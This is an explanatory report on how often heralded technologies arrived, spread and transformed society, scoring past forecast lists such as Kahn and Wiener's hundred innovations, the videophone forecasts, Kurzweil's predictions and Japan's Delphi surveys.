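# How often technologies heralded as transformative went on to transform society

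## What is being counted: heralded, arrived, widely used, transformative

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict which machines, materials and methods people will invent, when they will invent them, and how widely the inventions will spread. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) traces its modern form to 1945, when a committee under Theodore von Karman surveyed the technology of the Second World War for the US Army Air Forces and suggested directions for further research. Private firms took up the practice in the 1960s and 1970s, and experts, governments and magazines have published lists of coming technologies ever since. One of the most famous lists appeared in the 1967 book *The Year 2000*, in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organization, named one hundred innovations that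 they considered very likely before the century ended.

Enough time has passed for people to score some of these lists. The scores help in judging how far to discount similar new claims, including the claim that AI will transform society.

In this report, a technology is "heralded" if a published list, survey or forecast named it in advance as important or world-changing. The share of heralded technologies that transformed society is the number that went on to do so divided by the number heralded. Both numbers depend on how "heralded" and "transformed society" are defined, so two people who agree about the history of every technology can still get very different fractions.

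### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is the share of past cases in a defined group, called the reference class, that had a given outcome. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) contrasts base rates with what a forecaster knows about the case at hand. For a publisher guessing the sales of a new novel, the author, style and plot are case data, while the sales of novels in general are base-rate data. People rely heavily on the case data, even when there is little of it.

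The result is usually optimism. A building is finished on time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large. Kahneman and Tversky proposed asking how long such projects usually take, without trying to imagine how this one might go wrong. Similarly, a heralded technology has to work, serve a purpose people turn out to have, and sell at a price they will pay, all before something better comes along.

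Past cases can be similar in different ways. The novel could be grouped with other books by the same author, books on the same topic, or hardcover novels generally. A broad class supplies plenty of cases, but they may have little to do with the book, while a narrow class is closer to the book but may be too small to show the range of possible outcomes. Someone assessing a new household robot must likewise choose between all heralded technologies, heralded machines for the home, and earlier household robots, even though there may be only three of the last. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) describes it as an obstacle to estimating a single individual probability.

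Kahneman and Tversky thought that some long-range technology questions, such as the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 or the date of a cure for leukemia, had little or no relevant base-rate data. But they also suggested getting around this by comparing a different quantity. For example, the percentages by which two unrelated development projects overran their budgets are easier to compare than their costs. Scoring old lists of forecasts works the same way. A fax machine and a fusion reactor have little in common, but we can check whether each arrived by the date the forecaster gave. However, the resulting rate partly reflects forecasters' habits. A low rate may mean that technologies tend to disappoint, or only that whoever wrote the list was rash.

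The fraction also excludes technologies that changed society without appearing on anyone's list, so it doesn't measure how many of the great changes forecasters predicted.

### Three stages

A technology has arrived when it works and is available in the form the forecast described. It is in wide use when a large share of the people or firms that could use it do so. It has transformed society when a lasting change in how an economy or society works can be traced to it. Anyone counting transformations has to say how large a change is enough, and few technologies pass a demanding threshold. The National Research Council's definition of technology forecasting covers invention, timing and rate of diffusion, so it includes arrival and wide use but not transformation.

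At each stage, the outcome may be "on time", "late", "not yet", "replaced" or "never". "Replaced" means that people got what the forecast promised by other means. "Never" is always partly a judgment, since nobody can observe it. It means the judge thinks the idea was impossible or that everyone has given up on it. The lag is the time between two stages, such as arrival and wide use.

The videophone shows how far apart the stages can be. In the spring of 1969, the telephone company AT&T was about to start selling the Picturephone, a desk set with a screen about five inches square. *The Picture of the Future*, a special issue of the magazine of AT&T's laboratory, Bell Labs, contained a forecast for every stage. Commercial service would begin in mid-1970. Julius Molnar, the laboratory's executive vice president, wrote that before the turn of the century, Picturephone would displace existing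 means of communication much as the telephone had displaced letters and telegrams. The issue also predicted that people would make fewer trips for shopping and business, reducing the need for dense population centers.

Picturephone service began on schedule, with a first call on June 30, 1970 from the mayor of Pittsburgh to the chairman of the aluminum company Alcoa, but almost nobody bought it. AT&T had predicted 100,000 subscribers by 1975 and a million by 1980, according to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*, but a year after the launch Pittsburgh had 33 sets. Historic Pittsburgh's *Mayor Flaherty and the Picturephone* (1970), an archive record for a photograph of the first call, gives 38 sets at the start and five by 1974. Engadget puts the total in use at about 450 in 1973, the year AT&T stopped trying to market the service nationwide.

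Accounts of the failure differ. Historic Pittsburgh blames the cost, $160 a month for a single line. In *Anatomy of a failure* (1992), Noll called the technology "an impressive success" and thought it failed mainly because people had little need to see whoever they were telephoning, not because of the cost. Invention & Technology reached a similar conclusion when internet video was still a niche product, and described simulated eye contact as a poor substitute for the real thing.

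As a claim about what people want in general, that verdict was too strong. Pew Research Center's *How the internet and technology shaped Americans’ personal experiences amid COVID-19* reports that in April 2021, 81% of American adults said they had talked by video call since the pandemic began. Video calling remained common after the emergency. *How we communicate* (2026), a survey by the Australian communications regulator ACMA, found that 61% of adults there had made a video call through an app in the six months to June 2025. Noll may well have been right about the customers of 1970, who were looking at an expensive set that hardly anyone else owned. In *Fifty Years Into "Picturephones," CMU Revamps Original Machine With Modern Twist* (Young, 2020), the historian Andrew Meade McGee offers another explanation, that sudden widespread adoption often takes a disruption, such as a war or a crisis.

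The videophone arrived on time, but whether it came into wide use on time depends on which item is judged and, just as much, on when. AT&T's Picturephone was never widely used, while video calling reached most people roughly twenty years late, as an app on a device they had bought for other reasons. A judge in 2005 would probably have written "never" for both. The evidence on transformation is thinner. Pew Research Center found in April 2021 that 17% of adults were working from home all or most of the time, and that 68% said digital contact was useful but no replacement for meeting in person. These figures show a real change in working life during a pandemic, but they don't show that cities are less necessary, as Molnar had forecast.

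Supersonic passenger flight arrived but did not last. British planners imagined selling 150 to 500 supersonic airliners by the 1970s, according to Mental Floss' *Why the Concorde (And Supersonic Flight) Never Took Off*. Concorde and a Soviet rival entered service, but both remained rare, and no airline flies a supersonic jet today.

### How to mark an old list

A retrospective check needs a list fixed in advance, because one compiled later from memory will be full of famous triumphs and flops. The scorer then picks a scoring date, has judges rate every item, and reports the share that passed.

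Richard Albright did this for Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations, and Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes the procedure. The book itself supplied the scoring date. Eight judges with scientific backgrounds worked independently, giving each forecast a number from 1 to 5:

1. "Bingo", a remarkable prediction that had come true
2. "Okay", a good prediction that had come true
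3. "Not Yet"
4. "Oops", just wrong
5. "What?", as in what were they thinking

Albright averaged each forecast's eight ratings and counted the forecast as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45% of the forecasts met this standard, which fits the statement in Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) that the panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely.

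Under this cut-off, an item fails if six judges give it a 2 and the other two give it a 3, because the average is 2.25, even though three-quarters of the panel thought it had happened. An item with four 1s and four 3s averages exactly 2 and passes, although the panel was evenly split. Muehlhauser notes that averaging ranks like this is technically improper, but guesses that it made little difference to the overall picture.

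Vague wording makes forecasts harder to score. Albright's judges largely agreed about direct satellite broadcasts to home receivers but disagreed about "new techniques for keeping physically fit", which could mean many things. A scorer can drop the vague items, but that changes the denominator, and the remaining items may be easier or harder forecasts than those dropped.

Many lists attach a date to every item. The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s and 1960s, is a common way to get such dates from a group of experts. A Delphi survey puts the same questions to the same people two or more times and shows them the group's answers between rounds. The answers are anonymous, so that a senior or loud participant can't sway the rest, and the median is taken as the group's answer. *Analysis of the Future* (Helmer, 1967) gives the example of a panel estimating when a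 machine would score above 150 on standard IQ tests. The first answers ran from 1975 to 2100. The organizers sent back the median and the range covering the middle half of the answers, and anyone who still answered outside that range had to give a reason. They circulated those reasons in the third round and the objections to them in the fourth. By the end, the median was 1990 and the middle half ran from 1985 to 2000.

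The narrowing is typical. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reported pronounced convergence in most of RAND's trials. Convergence is weak evidence of accuracy, and in Helmer's example the year 2000 passed without any such machine. Helmer credited the shift to convincing arguments, but he also observed that people without strong convictions moved toward the median when they had to justify an extreme answer. The National Research Council notes that some researchers think the method suppresses valuable information for the sake of a group opinion. The method is very useful for scoring because it leaves a written forecast with a date on it.

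Some specialists object to this kind of scoring altogether. Cuhls (2016), in *Shaping the Future*, reports that Japan's early Delphi surveys scored between 66% and 73% when forecasts that came true only in part were counted. She then calls the count the wrong measure, because governments and companies sometimes drop a topic on purpose when their priorities change, and a survey that helped them decide was still useful. The National Research Council likewise judges a forecast by the decisions it leads to. This is a fair way to assess a forecasting program, but it doesn't change the base rate, because a technology that people deliberately abandoned still didn't arrive.

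### One list, three scores

The table is a made-up example in which a magazine in 1970 named ten technologies for the year 2000 and a panel scored them in 2005. The panel counts a technology as widely used if at least half of the households, firms or towns that could use it do. It counts a technology as transformative if a lasting change in where most people live or work is traceable to it. The battery qualifies as transformative because industry left the big cities once any town could store cheap power.

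| Invented technology | Arrival | Wide use | Transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town-sized storage battery | On time | Yes | Yes |
| Home water tester | On time | Yes | No |
| Glowing wallpaper | On time | Yes | No |
| Dictation typewriter | Late | Yes | No |
| Undersea freight tube | On time | No, one route | No |
| Commuter hovercraft | On time | No, hobbyists only | No |
| Robot barber | Late | Not yet | No |
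| Mail-order film cartridge | Replaced by something else | No | No |
| Self-repairing road | Not yet | No | No |
| Rain on demand | Never | No | No |
| **Share of the list** | **70%** | **40%** | **10%** |

A journalist could truthfully report that the magazine was 70%, 40% or 10% right, depending on whether the measure is arrival, wide use or transformation. The arrival score drops to 50% if late arrivals count as misses, and rises to 80% if the film cartridge gets credit because people ended up watching films at home some other way. The transformation score is even less firm because only one item, a battery, counts as transformative. If the panel changed its mind about a single item, that score would become zero or 20%.

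The share of technologies that transformed society also depends on which ones are in the denominator. One in ten is the right figure for someone reading the magazine in 1970, when nothing on the list existed. The rate rises to one in seven if we count only the technologies that arrived, and to one in four if we count only those that reached wide use. One in four is the right starting point for someone asking in 2005 about a new device that already works and that most households own.

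## Arrival: futurists' lists from before the war and from the 1960s

In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared predictions that Americans had made in those fifty years with what had happened since. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. The test was fairly generous, because a prediction could pass without having fully come true and even the newest ones were 36 years old.

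The predictions about how technologies would affect society were significantly less accurate than those about the technologies themselves. A prediction about effects can fail in more ways, since the technology has to arrive, people have to adopt it, and they then have to respond as the forecaster imagined.

Wise also found that general technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and that expertise in the particular field was unrelated to it. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change, so a low success rate for forecasts of new technology isn't a good reason to always predict the status quo.

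H. G. Wells did much better, according to one reader. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports that Paul Crabtree, a retired federal analyst, scored the dozens of predictions in Wells's 1901 book *Anticipations* and judged about 80% at least partly right and 60% "extremely accurate". Wells expected most people to travel in their own road vehicles and only heavy freight to go by rail. But he put the airplane in a footnote, expected greater New York to grow to 40 million people (it had 19 million when Crabtree was writing), and apparently never considered that women might go out to work in nearly the same numbers as men.

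Crabtree's percentages aren't a base rate for the forecasters of 1901. People still read Wells partly because so many of his forecasts turned out well, and few remember the contemporaries who guessed badly.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Albright's panel judged about 45% of the hundred innovations that Kahn and Wiener listed in 1967 to be successful forecasts. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright divided the list into nine fields: computers and communication, aerospace, defense, materials, environment, lifestyle, health, infrastructure and transportation, and biotechnology and agriculture. The success rate was about 80% in computers and communication and no more than 50% in any other field.

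The overall figure therefore overstates how well most of the list did. If computers and communication made up ten of the hundred forecasts, about 41% of the rest passed. If they made up 25, about 33% did.

Muehlhauser lists the items that the judges rated highest and lowest. The four best were:

- cheap, high-capacity communication, both worldwide and local
- pervasive business use of computers
- direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers
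- multiple uses for lasers, from measuring to welding

The four worst were:

- human hibernation for months or years
- nuclear explosives for mining, excavation and power
- cheap and reasonably effective ground-based missile defense
- human hibernation for hours or days

Hibernation appears twice on Kahn and Wiener's list, so one bad idea counted as two misses, and the hundred items are not all separate tests. The best-rated forecasts also tend to be broad. Dozens of products could have satisfied "multiple applications for lasers", while only one feat counts as hibernating for months. The panel also used a single score for forecasts about different stages of a technology. The forecast of pervasive business use of computers required wide use, whereas hibernation only had to work.

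The economist John Kay, in *The future is not what it used to be*, reviewed the same list in the late 1990s and found a similar split. In electronics, Kahn and Wiener had foreseen fax machines, real-time banking and credit systems, and personal pagers, "perhaps even two-way pocket phones". Very little on the list had happened outside electronics. People did not have personal flying platforms or programmed dreams, and no city was lit by an artificial moon. Kay thought automated grocery stores were feasible but that nobody wanted them. He also counted effective appetite and weight control as a miss. Drugs such as semaglutide have since made that prediction look much better, though they arrived some twenty years late.

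Even the computing forecasts were right only in outline. Kahn and Wiener pictured a terminal connected to a giant central machine. Kay notes that they did not anticipate miniaturization or processing cheap enough for people to own computers.

Albright attributes computing's strong showing to trends that were already easy to see by 1967. The technologies underlying computers and communication had been getting more capable and cheaper for some time. Greater capability made more complex applications possible. Lower costs let more people experiment and innovate, and their work kept the trends going. Albright advises forecasters to look for other technologies with similar trends.

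This is plausible, but easier to apply in hindsight. Transport had an impressive trend in 1967 too. The programmer Dan Luu, who has scored the records of several well-known futurists, describes how Alvin Toffler extrapolated from the speed of travel. It had risen from 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to 400 in 1938, 800 by 1958 and 18,000 in orbit soon after. Luu says Toffler tended to pick trends that were about to stop. Albright's emphasis on falling costs may help distinguish computing from transport, since computing kept getting cheaper while supersonic flight never became cheap. Even so, a forecaster in 1967 could not be sure which trends would last.

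A forecaster can predict a trend correctly and still be wrong about how people will use the technology. Luu cites the futurist Patrick Dixon, who correctly expected phone lines to become cheaper but wrongly concluded that people would have many of them at home.

### How confident were Kahn and Wiener?

Kahn and Wiener called their hundred innovations "very likely". They wrote that a responsible opinion could be found to argue "a great likelihood" that each one would come before 2000, and added, "We would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates." Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred to come true. Since about 45 did, he concludes that they were hugely overconfident. For comparison, he cites a review of experiments in which untrained people answered general knowledge questions of medium or greater difficulty. When they said they were 90%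 sure, they were right 70% to 80% of the time.

Muehlhauser considers and rejects a milder reading. Kahn and Wiener said they agreed with the *estimates*, and each estimate was only that an innovation had a great likelihood of happening. If "great likelihood" means between 65% and 90%, they should have expected between about 59 hits (65% of 90) and 86 hits (90% of 95), plus perhaps a few from the items they doubted. The actual figure of 45 is still well below that range.

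Muehlhauser bases his case for the stronger reading on a second list in the same book, of 25 "less likely but important possibilities". Kahn and Wiener called these "even money bets, give or take a factor of five", which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between about 17% and 83%. If all 25 were less likely than every item on the list of 100, then each of the 100 must have had a probability above 83%.

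The arithmetic is correct, but the inference assumes that Kahn and Wiener thought each of the hundred likelier than any of the 25. They could have called the 25 "substantially less likely" as a group while giving a few of them better chances than the weakest of the hundred. "Give or take a factor of five" could also mean that their guess of even odds was rough, rather than that the odds varied across items. Elsewhere they introduced the hundred as areas where innovation was "probable", which is weaker than "very likely". And a minimum chance of 83% per item doesn't by itself imply 90 or 95 hits.

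They seem to have expected between 60 and 95 successes and got about 45. They were overconfident on any of these readings, but it's unclear from the text by how much.

Kahn and Wiener seem to have meant their technology lists as predictions, although their introduction says the book is not an attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser thinks this disclaimer refers to the political and social scenarios that make up most of the book, and the structure of the lists supports him. Besides the hundred and the 25, Kahn and Wiener listed ten "radical possibilities" that they did not believe would occur by 2000, "or perhaps ever". It would be odd to sort technologies this carefully by likelihood without meaning to predict which ones would happen.

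In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky accepts that Kahn and Wiener sounded too sure, but thinks this is separate from whether they could make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. He repeatedly sees hit rates of 40% to 50%. He is right to separate confidence from accuracy when estimating a base rate of arrival, because the 45% would be the same however confident Kahn and Wiener had sounded. Their stated confidence matters when correcting a new forecaster's probabilities.

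Muehlhauser points out that nobody polled other experts in 1967 about the same hundred items, so there is no baseline for judging Kahn and Wiener's selection. It was very good if most informed people would have given the items a 10% chance, but showed no special insight if most would have said 45%.

### Expert panels from the same decade

In 1964, three years before *The Year 2000*, Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer published a Delphi survey for RAND in which 82 experts looked as far as fifty years ahead. It covered scientific breakthroughs, including the control of gravity, as well as population, automation, space, war and weapons. RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) reports that many of the experts' predictions came true, such as artificial organs.

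This survey shows that the panel foresaw some real technologies decades ahead. But it adds little to the evidence on how often forecasts succeed, because we can't calculate a base rate from examples of hits without a count of the misses.

Members of a less famous panel, which produced a Delphi forecast in 1969, were more critical of their work when researchers asked them to judge it several years later. Kreling's *Should we trust the oracle?* reports that the forecasts were over-optimistic and that many contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

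### A second opinion on the same list

Hines, who teaches in the University of Houston's foresight program, was surprised by how low Albright's result was, so he graded Kahn and Wiener's hundred predictions himself. He tried to grade strictly, and found that 49% had clearly occurred by the turn of the century and another 25% were close.

The two scores are only about four points apart, which is reassuring, although Hines already knew Albright's answer. Accepting the 25 near misses would have made a much bigger difference, raising Hines's score to 74%. Two people who put the score at half and at three-quarters could therefore disagree only about how to count those near misses.

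Karnofsky wanted a test less open to the charge of picking people who were famous for being right. In 2022 he worked with the research group Arb, which scored predictions from the nonfiction of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb gathered 475 files, covering about a third of that nonfiction, and had contractors mark each prediction as right, wrong, or ambiguous/near miss. Many predictions had no date, so Arb assigned them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions.

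The table uses Karnofsky's counts for predictions made at least thirty years ahead. The first three columns leave out ambiguous cases and near misses, as he does. The last column counts both as failures.

| Writer | All predictions | Technology only | Technology combined with economy or culture | All, unclear cases and near misses as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% (23 of 52) | 73% (11 of 15) | 32% (12 of 37) | 35% (23 of 66) |
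| Clarke | 47% (129 of 277) | 51% (85 of 167) | 40% (44 of 110) | 40% (129 of 325) |
| Heinlein | 32% (19 of 60) | 41% (14 of 34) | 19% (5 of 26) | 28% (19 of 67) |
| **Combined** | **44%** | **51%** | **35%** | **37%** |

All three writers did worse when a prediction involved the economy or culture as well as the technology. This result, from a later period and a different group of forecasters, fits Wise's finding about the effects of technology. Most of the predictions are Clarke's, so the combined row mainly reflects his record, but the gap is wider for the other two writers.

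Some of the individual forecasts came true and others did not. In 1964, Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use a phone's screen to study documents and read passages from books. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke expected satellites to let people contact their friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where those friends were. In 1949, he also thought that robot explorers would be dotted all over Mars within about 35 years.

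Arb also rated the difficulty of each prediction, meaning how far it departed from what people already expected. On the hardest ones, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24, and Heinlein 1 of 17. So Asimov's and Clarke's correct predictions weren't all easy ones, and Karnofsky's "fine" seems a reasonable description of their records. He calls Heinlein's record really bad.

Luu thinks Karnofsky is too generous throughout. Luu counts a near miss as a miss, and the last column of the table shows roughly what the scores would be under that rule, although it also penalizes predictions that were only ambiguous. Luu also objects to some of the items Arb marked as right. One is a passage of questions about whether computers might make professional sports too predictable, and it is hard to see what would have made it wrong. Others predict only that an existing trend will continue. Removing these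 items would probably lower the scores further, but Luu still expects all three writers to score well above the professional futurists he scored himself.

Some disagreements are about whether a forecast describes a technology's arrival or its widespread use. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel was much less than fifty years away. A scorer marked this as wrong, apparently taking it to mean travel for large numbers of people. As a forecast of arrival it was clearly right, since Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth twelve years later. Clarke's 1960 forecast of surgeons operating on distant patients described widespread use, with every hospital able to call on the best specialists. Remote surgery now exists, but Arb marked the forecast as wrong because such operations are rare.

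### Futurists who mark their own work

Forecasts tend to score higher when the forecasters or their colleagues grade them. Edward Cornish, a longtime editor of the magazine *The Futurist*, reviewed 34 forecasts from a 1967 issue thirty years after it appeared and counted 23 hits, or 68%. In *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?*, Hines compares this with his own 2009 review of 107 forecasts about 2025, which he and two colleagues had published in the 1990s. He judged 66% of them to be "on track".

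But "on track" is itself a forecast. Only four of the 107, or 4%, were already happening, and Hines expected another eight to arrive soon. He wrote that it would be more accurate to wait until 2025. That deadline has now passed, and some of the "on track" items have clearly failed. Antarctic icebergs are not used to water the Australian outback, and not all advanced nations have universal online voting. Others have come true, such as effective machine translation and artificial intelligence as an aid to professionals.

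Hines also asked other professional futurists to rate the forecasts. More than a dozen did, and their ratings averaged 3.42 out of 5, compared with his 4.05. They disagreed with him most about the category "Managing Our World", which he rated 4.50 and they rated 3.04, and about worldwide tensions, which he rated 4.45 and they rated 3.28. They rated the forecasts on automation and information technology slightly higher than he did. Hines remarks that developments in that area had often come faster than forecast, while genetics had progressed more slowly.

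The gap is far wider for the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* gives his own tally of 108 predictions. He rated 94% of them correct, with 89 "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years.

Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the forecasts into 172 predictions and asked volunteers to rate them. In the main group of nine, 42% of the ratings were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". In a separate group of volunteers, the figures were 30% and 57%. The volunteers may have misunderstood some predictions or been unaware of products that existed, but it would take a great many such mistakes to explain the gap between 42% and 94%.

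John Rennie's IEEE Spectrum article shows where much of the difference comes from. Kurzweil had predicted that three-dimensional chips would be common in 2009, and maintained that they were. Rennie cites a market survey's forecast that they would reach only about a quarter of the memory market, and 6% of the rest, by 2015. Kurzweil had also predicted that people would commonly use translation software to talk by phone across languages, and defended this by pointing to smartphone apps that had appeared at the end of 2009. Both technologies had arrived, but Kurzweil had forecast wide use, and he still counted both predictions as fully correct.

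Kurzweil's record also makes Albright's explanation look less complete. He relied on the kind of trend that Albright recommends, the rising power and falling cost of computing, and many of his predictions were about computers. Yet the outside raters scored him far below 80%. One likely reason is that he was more specific than Kahn and Wiener. A prediction that businesses will use computers everywhere is safer than a prediction that people will wear a dozen of them, networked together, in their clothes and jewelry.

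### The strictest marks

Luu gave Kurzweil 7%, or 4 correct out of 59. Luu used a different set of predictions from Armstrong's, taken from a Wikipedia list and with various target dates, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Luu gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%. He chose these people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, which at least kept him from hand-picking the least accurate forecasters.

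Luu takes each prediction literally, gives no credit for near misses, and drops anything too vague to be proved wrong. Other scorers often mark vague predictions, and safe ones about existing trends, as correct, so dropping them removes more hits than misses. Luu's percentages measure how often a futurist's specific claims came true exactly as stated, which makes them poor estimates of how many of the technologies eventually arrived.

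How the ratings are combined can also change the result a great deal. A later group of volunteers rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, and Karnofsky reports that 52% were flatly false. Luu replies that this figure is misleading because it comes from adding up individual votes, and the volunteers skipped different questions. When he averages the votes for each prediction instead, only 3 of the 105 (about 3%) round to "true", compared with 12% when votes are added up. Averaging also cuts the flatly false share from 52% to about 30% (32 of 105). Luu's objection to the method is fair, but an average rounds to "true" only when nearly all the judges agree, so his 3% shouldn't be read as Kurzweil's success rate.

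Even a high percentage of correct predictions is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill without some idea of how difficult the predictions were. Luu notes that the economist Bryan Caplan has won 23 of 23 bets on the future, mostly by taking the safe side against people with wild expectations. Nobody could foresee a major new technology this way, because it means betting on a big change only once the change is very likely.

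Luu disagrees with Wise about expertise. He scores nine predictions that the programmer Steve Yegge made in 2004 at about 50%, and says that Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s had an uncannily accurate vision of the internet. He credits both records to deep knowledge of the subject. However, he admits that he picked these examples from memory because he already thought their records were good. Yegge was also looking mostly five to ten years ahead in his own industry. Deep knowledge may well help that far ahead, and Wise's result, which comes from a broader collection of older predictions, doesn't rule it out.

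These lists best support a success rate of 40% to 50% for predictions about technology as a whole. Albright, Hines and Arb all found rates near that range using different judges, though the rate for the science fiction writers falls to between 35% and 40% if every doubtful case counts as a failure. The figures of two-thirds and above mostly come from people assessing their own work or their profession's, sometimes before the predictions' deadline. I would be wary of using the single-digit scores, because they reflect a prediction's exact wording as much as whether the technology arrived.

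As with the videophone, the scoring date matters. In a 1986 book about life in 2019, Clarke wrote that engineers were working on "computers that program computers", and that thousands of programmers would have to retrain as such machines came on the market. Arb marked this as wrong, which was fair for 2019. AI systems now routinely write programs, so a judge today would probably call at least the first half of the forecast late rather than wrong.

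## Japan's national surveys, scored twenty years on

Most of the lists so far came from single authors or small panels. Since 1971, Japan's government has surveyed thousands of specialists about the future of science and technology roughly every five years, and has later checked their forecasts. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, describes the series as the world's only uninterrupted one of its kind. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a research institute under the science ministry, took over with the fifth survey in 1992. Cuhls notes that Germany ran the same survey a year later.

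These are two-round Delphi surveys. Each "topic" is a short description of something that might happen, such as the development of an HIV vaccine. Respondents say how important the topic is and when they expect it to be realized. The surveys look thirty years ahead. The 1971 survey, which looked ahead to 2000, had 644 topics and 2,482 respondents. The 1992 survey, which looked ahead to 2020, had 1,149 topics and 2,385 respondents. NISTEP's *Request for Cooperation in the 12th Science and Technology Foresight Survey* (2024) describes about 836 topics reaching to 2055.

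The respondents are specialists, but often not in the exact area of the question. For NISTEP's *The 8th Science and Technology Foresight Survey* (2005), more than 170 experts on 13 panels chose 858 topics and nominated people to answer. NISTEP sent out 4,219 questionnaires and received 2,239 sets of answers from both rounds of the survey. In a typical area, 14% of the respondents had a high level of expertise and 60% had a low one.

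Kondo and Hiromatsu (1997), in *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology as Influenced by the Expertise*, found a similar mixture in the 1992 survey and argued that groups made up only of experts would give more reliable results. They may be right, but few of the 1992 forecasts had reached their predicted dates by 1997, so they could hardly have tested this claim against what happened. Wise found that expertise in a field was unrelated to accuracy, which is a reason to doubt it.

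Yokoo and Koshiba report in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* that the second round of the tenth survey moved the median date for only about a fifth of the topics, usually to two or three years later. The range of answers narrowed for about half of them.

### How the panels grade

With each new survey since 1992, expert panels have also graded the topics in old ones as fully realized, partially realized or not realized. The panels settle on each grade by consensus, according to the Japanese original of Yokoo's article (2010). A consensus grade hides any disagreement, unlike the separate ratings from Albright's judges.

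In NISTEP's 2005 review, "partially realized" could mean any of these:

- The topic describes several developments and only some of them have happened.
- The wording sets no measurable standard, so the topic could count as realized or not, depending on how one reads it.
- Only part of what the topic requires exists.

A vague topic can therefore earn partial credit because it is vague, whereas Luu would have dropped it.

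The panels also ignore lateness. Kishimoto, Yokoo and Tomizawa (2015) stress in *Trends in Major White Paper Policies on Forecasts That Came True* that the grade shows whether a topic had been realized after twenty years, not whether it was realized on the forecast date. For example, the 1971 survey forecast a worldwide real-time booking system for transport and hotels by 1980, and the graders counted it as realized by 1992. Yokoo explains that the panels didn't compare forecast and actual dates because it is sometimes hard to say exactly when a topic was realized.

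### The scores

The Institute for Future Technology's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* collects the grades each survey received about twenty years after its experts answered. The last column is the sum of full and partial realization.

| Survey | Graded in | Fully realized | Partially realized | Not realized | Full or partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 64% |
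| Second (1977) | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 84% |
| Third (1982) | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 71% |
| Fourth (1987) | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% | 71% |
| Fifth (1992) | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 68% |

The 70% success rate often quoted for these surveys gives partial realization full credit. It is roughly the figure Yokoo reports for all five surveys together as of 2009. Without any partial credit, the twenty-year scores range from 10% to 28%. For the 1992 survey, the same grades yield a success rate of about two in three with full credit for partial realization and one in ten with none.

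If a partial realization counts as half a hit, the scores range from 39% to 53%, close to the 40% to 50% that outside judges gave the American lists of the 1960s. But half is an arbitrary weight, because some partial realizations are working technologies that fell slightly short of the description, while others are early steps toward something that still doesn't exist.

Partial grades are also the least stable. In 2004, panels reassessed the surveys of 1971, 1977 and 1982, keeping every earlier grade of "realized" and reconsidering the others where they thought it necessary. The share graded fully realized rose in all three surveys, to 34%, 27% and 24% respectively. But for the 1977 survey, the combined share of fully and partially realized fell from 84% to 68%.

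Technologies seldom stop existing, so this drop must come mostly from how people judged or counted. The later panels may have been stricter about partial credit, or the 1994 graders may have left out topics that weren't due yet, in which case the 2004 count included some harder ones. The published figures for the 1987 survey also disagree. The Institute for Future Technology puts the survey's combined score in 2004 at 71%, while NISTEP puts it at 66%.

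NISTEP's 2005 review also has a small bias in its denominator. It left out topics due in 2005 or later unless they had already come true. For the 1987 survey, this added 64 early successes and removed 138 topics that were still pending. Counting only the 869 topics due before 2005 lowers the combined score from 66% to 64%.

### Why fewer topics came fully true

The share of topics fully realized after twenty years fell with every survey, from 28% for the 1971 survey to 10% for the 1992 survey. The Institute for Future Technology looked for an explanation in the mix of topics, which concern understanding a phenomenon, developing a technology, putting it to practical use, or its wide diffusion. Between the 1971 and 1992 surveys, the share of topics about understanding rose from 1% to 6%, and the share about wide diffusion from 19% to 27%. Diffusion depends on social conditions and is hard to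 grade, so panels often chose "partially realized".

The shift toward topics about understanding and diffusion is probably part of the reason, but it is too small to explain most of the fall. Suppose that those topics are never fully realized, and that the others are fully realized as often as they were in the 1971 survey. The others made up 80% of the topics in 1971 and 67% in 1992, so the share of all topics fully realized would have dropped from 28% to about 23%, not to the actual 10%.

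The experts' time horizons also lengthened. They expected 24% of the topics in the 1971 survey to be realized fairly soon, but under 2% of those in the 1992 survey. Topics that experts expect soon succeed more often, so this shift must have lowered the later scores. It doesn't explain the earlier decline, because full realization fell in the 1977 survey even though the share of near-term topics rose to 32%.

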